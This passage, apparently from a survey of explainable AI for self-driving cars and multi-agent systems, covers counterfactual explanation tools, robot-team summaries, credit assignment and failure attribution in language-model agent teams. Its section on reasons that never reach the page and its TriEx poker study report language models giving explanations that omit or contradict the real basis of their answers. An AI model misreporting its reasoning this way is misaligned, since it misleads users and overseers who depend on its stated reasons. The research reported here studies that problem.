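Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA in four simulated scenarios, including a roundabout and a merge into a queue of cars, with 100 replays for each question. Its answers agreed with explanations written by the designers of the car's planning software, two of whom also worked on CEMA. In the first scenario, CEMA picked out the main causes with as few as five replays, and in a version with 20 vehicles it still picked them out from 180 possible factors. The researchers coded the passengers' questions by hand, so they did not test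 whether software could understand a question in ordinary speech.

### Letting a language model ask the questions

CEMA used fixed grammatical rules to write its sentences, partly because its developers worried that a neural network would make things up. Two years later, *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presented AXIS, a system in which a language model chooses which alternatives to simulate and writes the explanation. The model can remove a vehicle, add one, make a vehicle do something else at a given moment, or query what a vehicle was doing. After each simulation, it reads the result, drafts an explanation and decides whether to request another simulation, for up to ten rounds.

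In one scenario, a user asks why a car moved to the left lane. The model DeepSeek-R1 tried the scene without another vehicle's merge, and then without that vehicle at all. The car stayed in its lane when the other vehicle didn't merge, and had nothing to avoid when that vehicle was gone, so the model named that vehicle as the cause.

The researchers tried AXIS with five language models in ten scenarios, with up to three questions each. A sixth model, Claude 3.5, acted as the judge. It compared each explanation with one written by the researchers and gave it a score for correctness from 1 to 5. It also used the explanation to pick the car's goal and next action from four options. The table compares explanations by each language model alone with those it produced using the simulator:

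| Language model | Correctness | Goal picked correctly | Next action picked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

With no explanation, the judge picked the right goal 56% of the time and the right action 53% of the time. A bad explanation could be worse than none, as Llama's were when it worked alone.

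Correctness improved with AXIS for all five models, but the comparison favored AXIS. It writes one draft per round, about five on average, and the researchers reported the draft that the judge scored highest for correctness and general quality. The language models working alone had no such choice of drafts. A real passenger has no expert answer to judge the drafts against, so she would probably see a smaller improvement.

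The predictions are a fairer test because they played no part in that choice. Goal prediction improved for four models, while action prediction improved for two and fell for three. The percentages are consistent with a set of 22 questions, so the largest fall, for DeepSeek-V3, would be only three questions and could easily be chance.

The evaluation involved no people, and the judge's preferences may differ from theirs. The judge often marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances, details the researchers suspect people would find superfluous. The researchers plan to test AXIS with people later.

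### When the simulator is wrong

Both systems explain what the simulated car does, which explains the real car only if the two behave alike. Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash assumed ideal sensors, and CEMA's tests assumed that the car had every other vehicle's position and speed. A simulator like that would have represented the woman in Tempe correctly from the start. The simulated car might then have braked in every replay, and the software could not have usefully explained why the real one did not.

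Replays can also leave out the behaviour that mattered. If the prediction software doesn't include the possibility that someone might cross mid-block, nobody will do so in any replay, and the system can't identify it as a cause. CEMA reduces this problem by giving every destination and route on its list at least a small probability, but this doesn't help with behaviour that isn't on the list.

Gyevnar and colleagues tested the effect of worse predictions by making the other vehicles' behaviour increasingly random, and the weights of the causes hardly changed. This is reassuring about vague predictions, but the test did not include faulty sensors or a simulated car that plans differently from the real one.

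With the recording from an ethical black box, an investigator could check the company's simulator by replaying the trip unchanged and seeing whether the simulated car does what the real one did. For the Tempe crash, the replay would have to reproduce the changing classifications and the second in which the system suppressed braking. If it didn't, there would be little point in using the simulator to work out what would have happened under other conditions. The investigator therefore needs access to the company's simulator as well as its logs.

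### What passengers make of the explanations

In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024), Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues asked people to explain what cars did in short videos. People often described the car as an agent with goals and beliefs, and their explanations seemed equally purposeful whether they were told a person or a computer was driving. This supports CEMA's practice of giving the purpose first. Describing a car this way is also convenient, and people who do it may not think the car has a mind.

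The habit of explaining a car's behavior through goals and beliefs can mislead when the car malfunctions. In Tempe, the software kept changing its classification of the woman and so failed to predict her path. No goal or belief of the usual kind describes that failure well, yet someone who saw the car fail to brake might conclude that it had decided to take a risk or expected her to stop.

Passengers say they want explanations. In a survey of 30 people, *What's Happening* (2025) found that 21 felt uneasy when they could not understand a self-driving car's behaviour, and 27 believed their trust would improve significantly if the car could explain its actions. These answers are respondents' predictions of how they would feel.

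Gyevnar and colleagues measured trust more directly in their study of CEMA. They first asked 54 people to explain the car's behaviour in the four scenarios. Another 200 people then rated a mixture of explanations for each scenario, drawn from five by CEMA and the 25 best by people. CEMA's explanations were rated at least as highly as the human ones, and significantly higher (by 0.22 points on a five-point scale) when nothing identified them as CEMA's. Half of the 200 filled in a trust questionnaire before reading any explanations and half afterwards. The second half trusted self-driving cars slightly more, by a statistically significant 0.11 points.

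That difference is hard to attribute to CEMA, because each person saw a mix of ten human and CEMA explanations per scenario, of which fewer than two on average came from CEMA. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that people who rated CEMA's explanations highly also reported more trust, while ratings of the human explanations were not significantly related to trust. But people who already like self-driving cars may rate a machine's explanations more generously. As in Winikoff's experiment, the machine also behaved sensibly throughout, so there were no faults for an explanation to expose.

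The content of an explanation seems to matter. Gyevnar and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zhang and others, *Tactical-Level Explanation is Not Enough*, in which explanations that mentioned only high-level manoeuvres, such as a lane change, had little effect on drivers' trust. *When2Talk* (2026), a paper on when an in-car assistant should speak, reviews further studies and reports that saying why a car acts can improve understanding and trust compared with only describing the action, and that spoken explanations can increase trust. Spoken explanations can also make the car seem more human, which is a poor reason to trust it. People's reactions depend on the perceived risk, the difficulty of the driving and whether the explanation is correct.

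Some cars on the road already offer simple explanations. According to *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), Tesla and Waymo both have interfaces that communicate with the people in the car. Those people may have different roles. A driver who supervises the software has to decide when to take over, so she needs to know when it is likely to fail. *When2Talk* cites evidence that telling people how uncertain a car is can help them judge its abilities. A passenger in a driverless taxi can do little more than ask it to stop, or choose another way home next time. An explanation might calm her after a sudden swerve, but the company's crash record would be more useful for deciding whether to ride again.

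## Explaining what a group of agents decided

A self-driving car has to predict what other drivers will do, but its own software makes the decision, so an investigator knows where to look for the reason. When a group of agents decides, the reason may be spread across several members. In the earthquake example, the drone and the tracked robot each left the east stairwell to the other, and neither robot's log shows that both stayed away.

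Members of a group may also want different things. A decision that suits the group can be bad for one person in it, who is then likely to ask why. An honest answer may reveal something about the others that they would prefer to keep private.

### Two teachers and one classroom

In *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments*, Kraus, Azaria and colleagues (2019) propose a research field for explaining decisions that involve several agents. They note that earlier work mostly tried to increase trust in opaque systems with an agreed goal, such as accuracy. When a system balances many people's wishes, its decisions may need explaining even if its programmers fully understand it, because its users don't know whose wishes it weighed or how. Kraus and colleagues therefore aim for explanations that make people more satisfied with the decision.

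In one of their examples, Alice and Bob each have to teach for four hours in the same classroom on the same day:

| | Prefers | Can also teach | Cannot teach | Gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10 am–2 pm | 8–10 am | After 2 pm | 8 am–12 noon |
| Bob | 10 am–3 pm | 9–10 am, 3–4 pm | 8–9 am, after 4 pm | 12 noon–4 pm |

Suppose Bob asks why he can't finish at 3 pm. If he taught from 11 am to 3 pm, Alice would have only three hours before him and would need a fourth after him, when she can't work. If each teacher works one unbroken stretch, no other schedule is possible, because between them they are available from 8 am to 4 pm and need exactly those eight hours.

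The full explanation reveals to Bob that Alice can't work after 2 pm. Kraus and colleagues ask whether the system should disclose this, and whether it matters if the two are friends or strangers. The system could instead say, also truthfully, that no schedule would let Bob finish by 3 pm, without mentioning Alice. But with only two teachers, Bob can easily work out that she is the reason. On a staff of sixty, she would be harder to identify, but the system would have to search far more constraints for the few that matter to Bob.

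Alice might have a different complaint, because only two of her four hours fall in her preferred time, compared with three of Bob's. A chart of everyone's preferences would show her that the schedule was unavoidable, but also that Bob got the better deal, which might leave her less satisfied.

Kraus and colleagues suggest that software should generate several explanations and use a model of the user to choose the one likely to satisfy her most. This could favor an explanation that pleases the user over one that answers her question. In another of their examples, Bob shares a taxi with Alice and is upset that it drops her off first. The system could tell him that her stop is on his way and adds only five minutes, or that sharing saves him $10. The second explanation might please him more, but it isn't the reason for the order of the stops. Kraus and colleagues assume that the system offers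 only true explanations, but a true explanation can still fail to answer the question.

Their paper is a proposal and reports no experiment. They recommend measuring how satisfied people are with a decision when given different explanations or none, which would show whether explanations make people happier with it.

### Reducing joint behaviour to a chart

The school's software works from a list of constraints that a person can read. No such list exists in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn their policies in a shared environment. The number of joint situations also grows very fast as agents are added. If one robot can be in any of 100 places, three robots can be in a million combinations of places.

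Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, developed a way to summarise such a team. In their main example, a drone and two ground robots have three tasks. The drone and a ground robot must rescue a victim together, both ground robots must move an obstacle, and any of the three can put out a fire. The software produces a summary as follows:

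1. The user chooses some yes-or-no features, such as whether a robot has detected the victim or completed the rescue.
2. The software runs the trained robots many times and records only these features.
3. It counts how often each combination of features leads to each other one, and draws a graph whose arrows carry these probabilities.
4. It finds the most probable path from the start of the mission to the end.
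5. It keeps only the moments on that path when robots finish a task.

The fourth step finds the path with the highest overall probability. Following the most likely arrow each time can miss this path. For example, a path with steps of probability 0.9 and 0.5 has an overall probability of 0.45, while a path with two steps of 0.7 has 0.49. The software assigns each arrow a length of −log *p*, where *p* is its probability. Adding these lengths is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so a standard shortest-path algorithm finds the most probable path.

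In the example, the graph had 63 states and 577 arrows, which nobody could take in at a glance. The summary has three columns:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Victim | – | Fire |
| Ground robot 1 | – | Obstacle | – |
| Ground robot 2 | Victim | Obstacle | – |

An operator can immediately see which robots work together and plan her own work around that, but she can't tell how probable the sequence is. If the robots have many ways to finish the mission, even the most probable sequence may be unlikely.

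### Why the robots did not do something else

An operator might also ask why the two ground robots don't move the obstacle in a certain situation. The software compares that situation with every situation in the graph where they do. The Quine–McCluskey algorithm finds a minimal logical formula that distinguishes it from the others, and a template turns the formula into a sentence. In one case the answer is that neither robot has detected the obstacle.

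The difference that the formula identifies may not be a cause. When Boggess and colleagues applied an existing single-robot method to the team, its explanation of the drone's rescue included an irrelevant fact, that a ground robot had not detected the fire, and left out that the drone needed a ground robot's help. Their version uses knowledge of the tasks to limit the comparison to the robots and features that matter. It produced explanations within seconds for up to 19 warehouse robots, while the unfiltered method did not finish some of the larger problems within an hour.

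The filter can also hide behavior the developer didn't expect. Suppose the robots have learned to avoid the obstacle whenever they can see the fire. If the developer has marked the fire as irrelevant to the obstacle, no answer will mention this connection.

*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) points out that these answers describe the paths the agents are likely to take, although they look like explanations of particular decisions. An investigator who asks why the robots left an obstacle in place on one occasion will learn only what they usually do.

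A year later, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, extended the method to questions about the order of tasks. Suppose a user wonders why robots I and II don't move the obstacle first, after which robot I would rescue the victim alone and robots II and III would fight the fire. The software handles the question like this:

1. It searches the graph for any path on which these events happen in this order. If it finds one, it reports that the plan is possible.
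2. If it finds none, it runs the robots again from the situations that came closest to the plan, in case the earlier runs missed something.
3. If there is still no such path, it finds the first step that fails, reports what was missing and makes the smallest change that repairs the step.
4. It checks the repaired plan and continues until the whole plan works.

Here the user gets two reasons. The robots have to put out the fire before they move the obstacle, and robot I needs robot III's help with the victim. The software repairs each failure and carries on, so the user learns both reasons from one question. The slowest test, with nine agents, took about two minutes.

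In these answers, "cannot" means only that the software found no run in which the robots did something. In the tests, the extra search consisted of ten runs of up to 50 steps each. The obstacle may be movable while the fire burns, and the robots may never have learned to move it then. A fire officer who takes "cannot" as a fact about the building might keep her own crew waiting unnecessarily.

### Robots without a shared clock

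Both methods assume that the software can observe the whole team at once. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) covers robots that each follow their own policy and see only what is nearby. Without a common clock, it is sometimes impossible to tell which of two robots finished its task first.

The new software builds a diagram from each robot's own log. Every task appears once, labelled with the robots that completed it, and arrows connect each robot's tasks in order. Suppose the drone inspects a roof and then helps rescue a victim. The tracked robot measures gas, helps with the same rescue and then checks the basement. The diagram shows that the roof inspection and the gas measurement both came before the rescue, but not which came first. If the officer asks what happens after the gas measurement, the answer is that the robots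 rescue the victim and *may* inspect the roof.

This wording reflects the gaps in the logs, but it can give the user very little information. In a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the answer to one kind of question contained 153 possible conditions and no definite ones. The diagrams also vary from run to run. A hundred runs with nine rescue robots produced a hundred different diagrams, so an officer who studies one sees only one way a mission might go.

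### Whether people understood the team better

Boggess and colleagues tested all three methods on people they recruited through university mailing lists. Participants used the explanations to answer questions about what the robots would do, and earned a bonus for correct answers. Each participant tried both the new method and an alternative:

| What participants saw | People | New method | Alternative |
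|---|---|---|---|
| Charts or animations (2022) | 116 | 1.8 of 2 correct | 0.9 |
| Filtered or unfiltered answers (2022) | 116 | 5.2 of 6 | 2.3 |
| Answers about the order of tasks (2023) | 88 | 3.1 of 4 | 0.6 |
| Summaries of robots without a shared clock (2025) | 20 | 4.25 of 6 | 3.1 |

All four differences were statistically significant. A further study of 21 people in 2025 found that the answers containing "may" also led to more correct predictions.

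None of these studies included a group without explanations, so the size of the benefit depends on how good the alternative was. The alternative in the 2023 study was poor. It reported only the first failure in a plan and could miss that a task needed two robots. Participants who received it scored 0.6 on average, well below the 2 expected from guessing "yes" or "no", although they could also choose "not sure".

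Participants also rated whether the explanations let them know how trustworthy the robots were. In the 2023 study, these ratings did not differ significantly between the two methods, even though people answered about five times as many questions correctly with the new one. Boggess and colleagues suggest that learning which conditions a plan lacks doesn't help people judge how reliable the robots are. This seems right, because an officer who knows that robot I needs robot III can plan the mission better but still doesn't know how often the pair will fail. The filtered answers of 2022 and the "may" answers of 2025 did score significantly higher on this question than their alternatives, so the result may depend on what the explanation contains.

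### Dividing the credit

Someone who manages a team of agents may want to know how much each one contributes. Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide a joint payout. An agent's Shapley value is the amount it adds when it joins the team, averaged over every order in which the members could join.

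For a set *N* of *n* agents, let *v*(*S*) be the total reward that a group *S* earns. The credit for agent *i* is

*φ*<sub>i</sub> = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

summed over every group *S* that does not include *i*. The second bracket is what *i* adds to the group. The first is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

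Suppose agent A earns 4 alone, B earns 2 alone, and together they earn 10:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 4 | 6 |
| B, then A | 8 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

A gets credit for 6 and B for 4, which adds up to the 10 they earned together.

With 20 agents, an exact calculation would need the reward of more than a million different groups. Heuillet and colleagues therefore run a random sample of groups with and without each agent, and average the differences in reward. Even so, running 1,000 samples per agent for a team of five took about ten hours on a desktop computer.

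The researchers tested the method on a chasing game with three predators and one prey. When they gave the predators different speeds, the credits followed the order of speed and matched how often each predator caught the prey. In a second game, six agents picked apples from trees that stop producing if an agent strips them bare. One agent's credit was close to zero because it was wandering without picking anything. When the researchers removed it, the team's total reward stayed at about 450. A developer could use this result to train a smaller team at lower cost.

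The credits depend on what takes the missing agent's place. Heuillet and colleagues tried letting the missing agent do nothing, act at random or copy a teammate's actions. In the apple game, the credits from doing nothing and from copying a teammate differed by about 73 points on average, a large amount for a team that earned 450. They prefer doing nothing, because an agent that moves at random can kill trees and distort the comparison.

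As they acknowledge, the number is an average over many runs, so it can't explain a particular run or action. The drone and the tracked robot might both have high credits over a hundred missions, and the officer still wouldn't know why they missed the stairwell.

The Shapley value also doesn't show how much the agents gain by cooperating. If A earned 6 alone, B earned 4 alone and together they earned 10, cooperation would add nothing, but the credits would again be 6 and 4. Someone deciding whether to send A by itself needs to know which case applies, since A alone would earn 4 in the earlier example and 6 in this one. The rewards of the separate groups would show the difference, but the Shapley calculation averages them.

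Heuillet and colleagues suggest that the public might use the values to hold agents accountable, but their experiments did not involve users. Researchers have continued to refine the approach; Boggess and colleagues cite papers from 2024 and 2025 on measuring each agent's importance.

### Agents that explain themselves to each other

Agents in a group may also need to know one another's reasons, although the 2019 literature review found that almost all agents explained themselves only to people. In the 2020 discussion paper *Not just for humans*, Omicini imagines a legal system in which some agents have learned from databases and others reason logically from a representation of the law. Both kinds of agent can already exchange messages in a shared language.

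Suppose the learned agent predicts that a claimant will win, and the logical agent concludes that she missed the deadline. If they share only these conclusions, neither agent has a basis for deciding which to revise. If the learned agent adds that it based its prediction on cases from before the deadline became stricter, the logical agent can discount the prediction.

Omicini compares learned models to human intuition, which is fast and often successful but hard to share. People share an intuition by giving a rational account of it, and he wants agents to do the same with symbols. He defines explanation as restating something in a different form, as a teacher does when she draws the curve that an equation describes. He treats the listener's understanding as a separate matter. *An Abstract Framework for Agent-Based Explanations in AI* (Ciatto, Calvaresi and colleagues, 2020) also separates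 explanation from interpretation.

Omicini remarks in passing that people sometimes make up the rational account. Doing so would be a serious fault in an agent. If the learned agent made up its reason about old cases, the logical agent would discount a prediction that might be sound.

Ciatto, Magnini and colleagues (2023), in *A General-Purpose Protocol for Multi-Agent based Explanations*, specify what the two sides can send each other. One agent asks for a recommendation and the other provides it, using 13 types of message. If the coordinating robot asks the drone which door the crew should use, some of the messages would be:

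| Type of message | Content in this example |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | The east door |
| Why | A request for the reasons for the east door |
| Why not | A request to compare it with the west door |
| Details | The east door is closest to the stairs |
| Comparison | The west door is also usable, but further from the stairs |
| Invalid | The west door is not usable, because rubble blocks it |
| Unclear | A report that the explanation did not help |

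The protocol builds on an earlier one for recommending recipes, which attached an explanation to every suggestion. In the new version, the side that receives the recommendation decides whether to ask for reasons and in how much detail. The protocol determines which messages can follow which, but developers decide what an explanation contains. Ciatto and colleagues also describe PyXMas, a software library that implements the protocol. Either side can be a program, though they expect the one asking for explanations will usually be a human.

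Two agents could follow these rules perfectly and still be unable to interpret each other's reasons. Agents with different designs store their beliefs and goals in different forms, so Beaumont, Yan and Collier, in *Towards an Ontology for Uniform Representations of Agent State*, look to a common vocabulary that all agents could use. They call explanation between agents "an emerging approach". Yan (2025), in *Engineering Inter-Agent Explainability in BDI Agents*, a talk at the EXTRAAMAS workshop, argues that belief-desire-intention agents are a natural place to start because they already store their reasons explicitly. Agents built on language models can avoid the vocabulary problem by writing their reasons in plain English, but those reasons may still be invented.

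Patil (2022), in *Explainability in autonomous pedagogically structured scenarios*, describes a teacher agent that assigns tasks to learner agents, which then explain what they did and why. Patil warns that agents might share false plans because of malice, faults or pressure to reach a goal. For a machine, "trusting" another agent means following a rule about how much weight to give its reports. An explanation can improve that rule only if the receiver can check the explanation, for example by sending the tracked robot to look at the west door.

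Patil's paper contains no experiment, and most of this work still focuses on designing the messages rather than measuring their effects. A direct test would be fairly easy to run, since it would need no volunteers. Researchers could give one agent in a simulated team a faulty sensor, run the team with and without reasons attached to its messages, and count the successful missions. They should also test messages with only a confidence score attached, to check that the reasons help more than a score alone.

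## Teams of language-model agents

A language model is a neural network that produces text, so an agent built on one can give reasons in plain English without a separate explanation program. Many such agents write out their reasoning before they act, and in a team they also message one another. A fire officer who delegated a job to such a team could read the whole transcript afterwards.

The reasoning an agent writes down may not be what led to its action, and one agent's mistake may go unnoticed until another agent has relied on it.

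### How a team works

Typically one agent, the orchestrator, takes the user's task, splits it into parts and assigns them. A developer gives each of the other agents a role, mostly through written instructions. One might search the web, another write and run code, and another check the results. They act through tools, which are ordinary programs such as a browser or a calculator. The model writes a command, and the tool runs it and returns the output as text. Some teams also have a shared memory, a file or database that any agent can read and add to. The agents may all run on the same language model, in which case they differ only in their instructions, their tools and what each has read so far.

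Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, describe a team that had to count the films that two rankings had in common. Three steps of its log matter:

| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 | An agent called WebSurfer found a table that put *Demon Slayer* tenth in the domestic ranking and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. |
| 16 | An agent called Assistant compared the rankings, but counted *Wonder Woman 1984* in the domestic top ten and left out *Demon Slayer*. |
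| 19 | The team reported five films in common. The correct answer was six. |

The wrong answer appeared at step 19, but the mistake came earlier, even though the web search had found the right table. If asked why the answer was five, the team could truthfully say that its comparison had found five, but that wouldn't reveal the mistake. To find it, someone has to go back to step 16 and compare what Assistant read with how it used that information.

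### Reasons that never reach the page

Experiments show that a language model can write fluent reasoning that leaves out the main reason for its answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions after worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models often switched to (A) on the new question and wrote a plausible argument for it, without mentioning the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers added hints to questions for models that write long reasoning before answering. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so these percentages are out of date.

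*TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Alpha Arena, a competition in which language models traded cryptocurrency and stocks on live markets, with money at stake. Here too, the models' explanations often didn't match their trades.

Unlike an explanation written afterwards, a language model's written reasoning can affect its answer, because the model generates each word using the words before it. But the model also does much computation that never appears as words, and the text need not include every influence on the answer. Other agents in a team then treat the text as information, so an invented reason can spread.

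### What builders mean by transparency

Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 employees of one large technology company. Each had built a working multi-agent tool or a prototype, and used it in daily work. Eight had technical jobs, such as software developer, and five had jobs such as product manager or designer. Only one of the interviewers' questions asked explicitly about transparency, but participants kept bringing it up. They wanted different things from it, depending on whom they had in mind:

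| For whom | What participants wanted |
|---|---|
| Developers | Step-by-step records of what each agent did and knew, to find bugs, and open code that lets others reproduce the results |
| Users | A plain account of what the system can and can't do, short summaries, and a picture of how the agents work together |
| Auditors and regulators | A record of which data the agents used and how they reached an answer, plus documents on training data, known biases and licences |

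Some of these wishes conflict. One participant thought it too early to make such systems transparent to ordinary users, and wanted developers to "see the inner workings" first. Another complained that agents "talk a lot", which makes them hard to follow. Participants also disagreed about how to display what agents do. One suggested showing a group chat if the agents talk in a group, or a flow diagram if they follow a business process. Another objected that an interface need not be a chat just because the agents talk to each other.

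P06, the participant whose remark gave the paper its title, said that transparency matters for trust in the long run, when a business depends on a system, but that the people deciding whether to adopt it would first say "prove it", because they want to know whether it works at all. So a developer with limited time builds what gets the system adopted, and customers ask for transparency only once they rely on it. Another participant said that developers, too, usually start to think about transparency when something goes wrong.

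By then it may be too late to collect the necessary information. The researchers who tried to add explanations to a military simulator found that its logs lacked the purpose of each action, and they had to fill in some of the missing facts by hand. A team of language-model agents has the same problem if nobody saved the information each agent had when it acted. Saving it takes fairly little work compared with designing explanations for users, so developers can avoid part of the dilemma by keeping full records from the start and deciding later how to present them.

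"Prove it" is also a request for a track record, which Baron thinks can justify trust without explanation. But the phrase is only one person's guess about what customers want. Naik and colleagues note that they recorded perceptions at a single company, whose staff may have had more expertise and resources than people elsewhere. They did not test whether any of the features participants asked for would help people judge a system better.

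### Finding the step that caused a failure

Reading a long log by hand to find the cause of a failure takes hours, so researchers have tried to automate the search. The task, called failure attribution, is to use the complete log of a failed run to identify the step that caused the failure and the agent responsible.

This needs a definition of "caused". Most researchers look for the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run. If the log has steps 1 to *n*, the decisive step is

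*t*\* = min { *t* : step *t* was wrong, and the run succeeds if step *t* is corrected }.

In the film example, *t*\* is 16. If Assistant had read the table properly, the count would have been six.

The definition works less well when a failure has several causes. In the earthquake example, either the drone or the tracked robot could have saved the mission by searching the east stairwell. The definition names whichever robot decided first, although the fault lay in the rule they shared.

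Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the task and the first benchmark for it, called Who&When. They gathered logs of failures from 127 multi-agent systems, and people labelled the agent and the step at fault. Even the people did not always agree. The researchers then asked language models to find the same answers in three ways:

1. **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
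2. **Step by step:** the model reads one step after another and stops when it thinks the decisive error has occurred.
3. **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on.

The best scores were 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

Naming the agent is easier than finding the step because, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, an agent may speak many times in one log. A model can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that every method it compared was markedly worse at finding steps than agents. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 read whole logs from 58 failures of hand-designed teams. The model named the right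 agent in 36 and the right step in two.

A developer who knows only which agent caused the failure still has to read much of the log. But an answer that misses the exact step by a little can still be useful. When Deng and colleagues repeated the all-at-once method with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it found the exact step in only 14.7% of logs but came within three steps in 72.8%.

Their own method, DeFA, tries to reconstruct how the mistake travelled:

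1. It works out which steps supplied instructions or information to which later steps, and draws these links as a graph.
2. It marks steps that may have broken the task's requirements.
3. It follows the links backwards to find where the bad information came from and forwards to see whether later steps used it, made it worse or corrected it.
4. A language model compares the suspicious steps. For each plausible cause, it judges whether the agent could have done the right thing at that point and whether this would have saved the run.

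In the film example, the links run from step 12 to 16 to 19. DeFA compares the table with Assistant's reading of it and correctly picks step 16.

Debrief reruns its simulated pilot to check whether a correction works, but DeFA relies only on a language model's prediction of what would have happened. Other researchers replay failed runs with changes, which gives better evidence but takes more computation. A replay may also go differently simply because language models vary from one run to the next.

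CoLFA, the method of Luo and colleagues, shortens the log by working backwards from the final result and keeping steps that handed over work or that share distinctive details, such as a number or a name. It also replaces repeated passages with references to where they first appeared. With GLM-5.3-Flash, it found the exact step in 46.7% of the Who&When logs, compared with 39.1% when the same model got every step in full. Too much information seems to hinder a language model reading a log, as it did some people in the Oregon State study.

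The best results of 2026 are much better than those that Zhang and colleagues reported when they introduced the benchmark:

| | Logs | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best scores | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues, with GLM-5.2 | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Luo and colleagues, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Who&When, with the correct answers supplied | 69.6% | 46.2% |
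| Luo and colleagues, with GLM-5.3-Flash | LongRCA, with no answers supplied | 52.3% | 23.6% |

Some of the improvement is possible without methods invented in 2026. West, Weng and colleagues introduced A2P later in 2025 in *Abduct, Act, Predict*. When Luo and colleagues ran it with Claude Sonnet 5.5, it found the exact step in 43.5% of the Who&When logs.

The second and third rows don't show that one method beats the other, because Luo and colleagues used different models and gave them the right answer to each task. The last row is probably the most realistic. LongRCA contains 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps, and even the best method in that comparison identified the exact step less than a quarter of the time. Its guesses were off by about 35 steps on average.

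#### Planted errors and natural ones

Scores are much higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept only the runs that failed as a result. This produced 12,326 failed runs whose cause of failure is known for certain.

Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a small program to find the errors in the text-only part of this collection. It counts words and word fragments in each step and learns which ones distinguish the faulty step from the others in the same run. It found the exact step 91% of the time, but 27% of the time when the researchers trained and tested it on 218 naturally occurring failures.

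Part of this drop arose because the natural runs were longer, averaging about 27 steps compared with six, and the program had far fewer examples to learn from. But another test suggests that planted errors are also easier to recognise. The researchers removed the tasks and masked the words that carried the content, which makes it hard to tell whether a step is mistaken. The program still found 87% of the planted errors. It may have been detecting traces left by the planting, such as a change of style.

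The program also had trouble with unfamiliar kinds of team. On software frameworks that were not in its training data, it found 49.0% of the errors overall, slightly fewer than the 49.4% that always choosing the last step would have found. The frameworks contributed very different numbers of runs, and if each counts equally, the program scores 55%, compared with about 29% for the last step. A company with its own design of team should test such a program on its own failures before relying on it.

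Attribution can already help developers. When Deng and colleagues gave their diagnoses to a system that turns past runs into written advice for agents, the agents solved 6 to 15 percentage points more of the test tasks than they did with the system's usual feedback. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not rerun the teams after correcting the steps their method identifies as causes, to see whether this fixes the failures.

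The method is less useful to someone deciding whether to delegate. It starts from a run known to have failed, much as accident investigators start from a crash and the car's logs, but the person who asked about the films didn't know the answer was wrong.

### Checking an agent's reasons at the poker table

An agent's stated reasons are easier to check where outside evidence exists. Wang and colleagues chose poker for their framework TriEx because a computer can calculate how strong each hand is, while the players have to guess one another's cards and habits. They had six language models play Texas Hold'em against each other and against five simple programs with fixed styles, such as one that bets aggressively with almost any hand.

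TriEx records three views of each decision:

- **The agent's view of itself.** Before it acts, the agent writes a short reason and fills in a form with its intended action and the facts it relies on.
- **The agent's view of the others.** It keeps a profile of every opponent, with scores from 0 to 1 for traits such as aggressiveness and willingness to take risks, and updates them after each hand.
- **An outsider's view.** Another language model, acting as auditor, compares the agent's reasons and profiles with its actions and with facts from the game. A simple rule-based program makes a separate check.

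One of these facts is how much the agent must pay to stay in the hand. If the pot holds 100 chips and staying in takes another 50, the agent would be playing for 150, so it breaks even if it wins one time in three. Suppose the computer puts the agent's chance of winning at 15%, but the agent pays and writes that the odds are in its favour. That reason contradicts the numbers, so the auditor should label it "rationalised". The auditor also uses this label for implausible reasons and for reasons that leave out a belief relevant to the decision.

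Poker gets more complicated as a hand goes on. At first each player sees only two private cards. Then three shared cards appear (the flop), followed by a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with betting at each stage. Rationalised reasons became much more common after the first stage:

| Stage | Decisions | Rationalised, according to the auditor | Rationalised, according to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
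| Before the flop | 1,533 | 31% | 15% |
| Flop | 411 | 61% | 27% |
| Turn | 291 | 64% | 33% |
| River | 192 | 65% | 39% |

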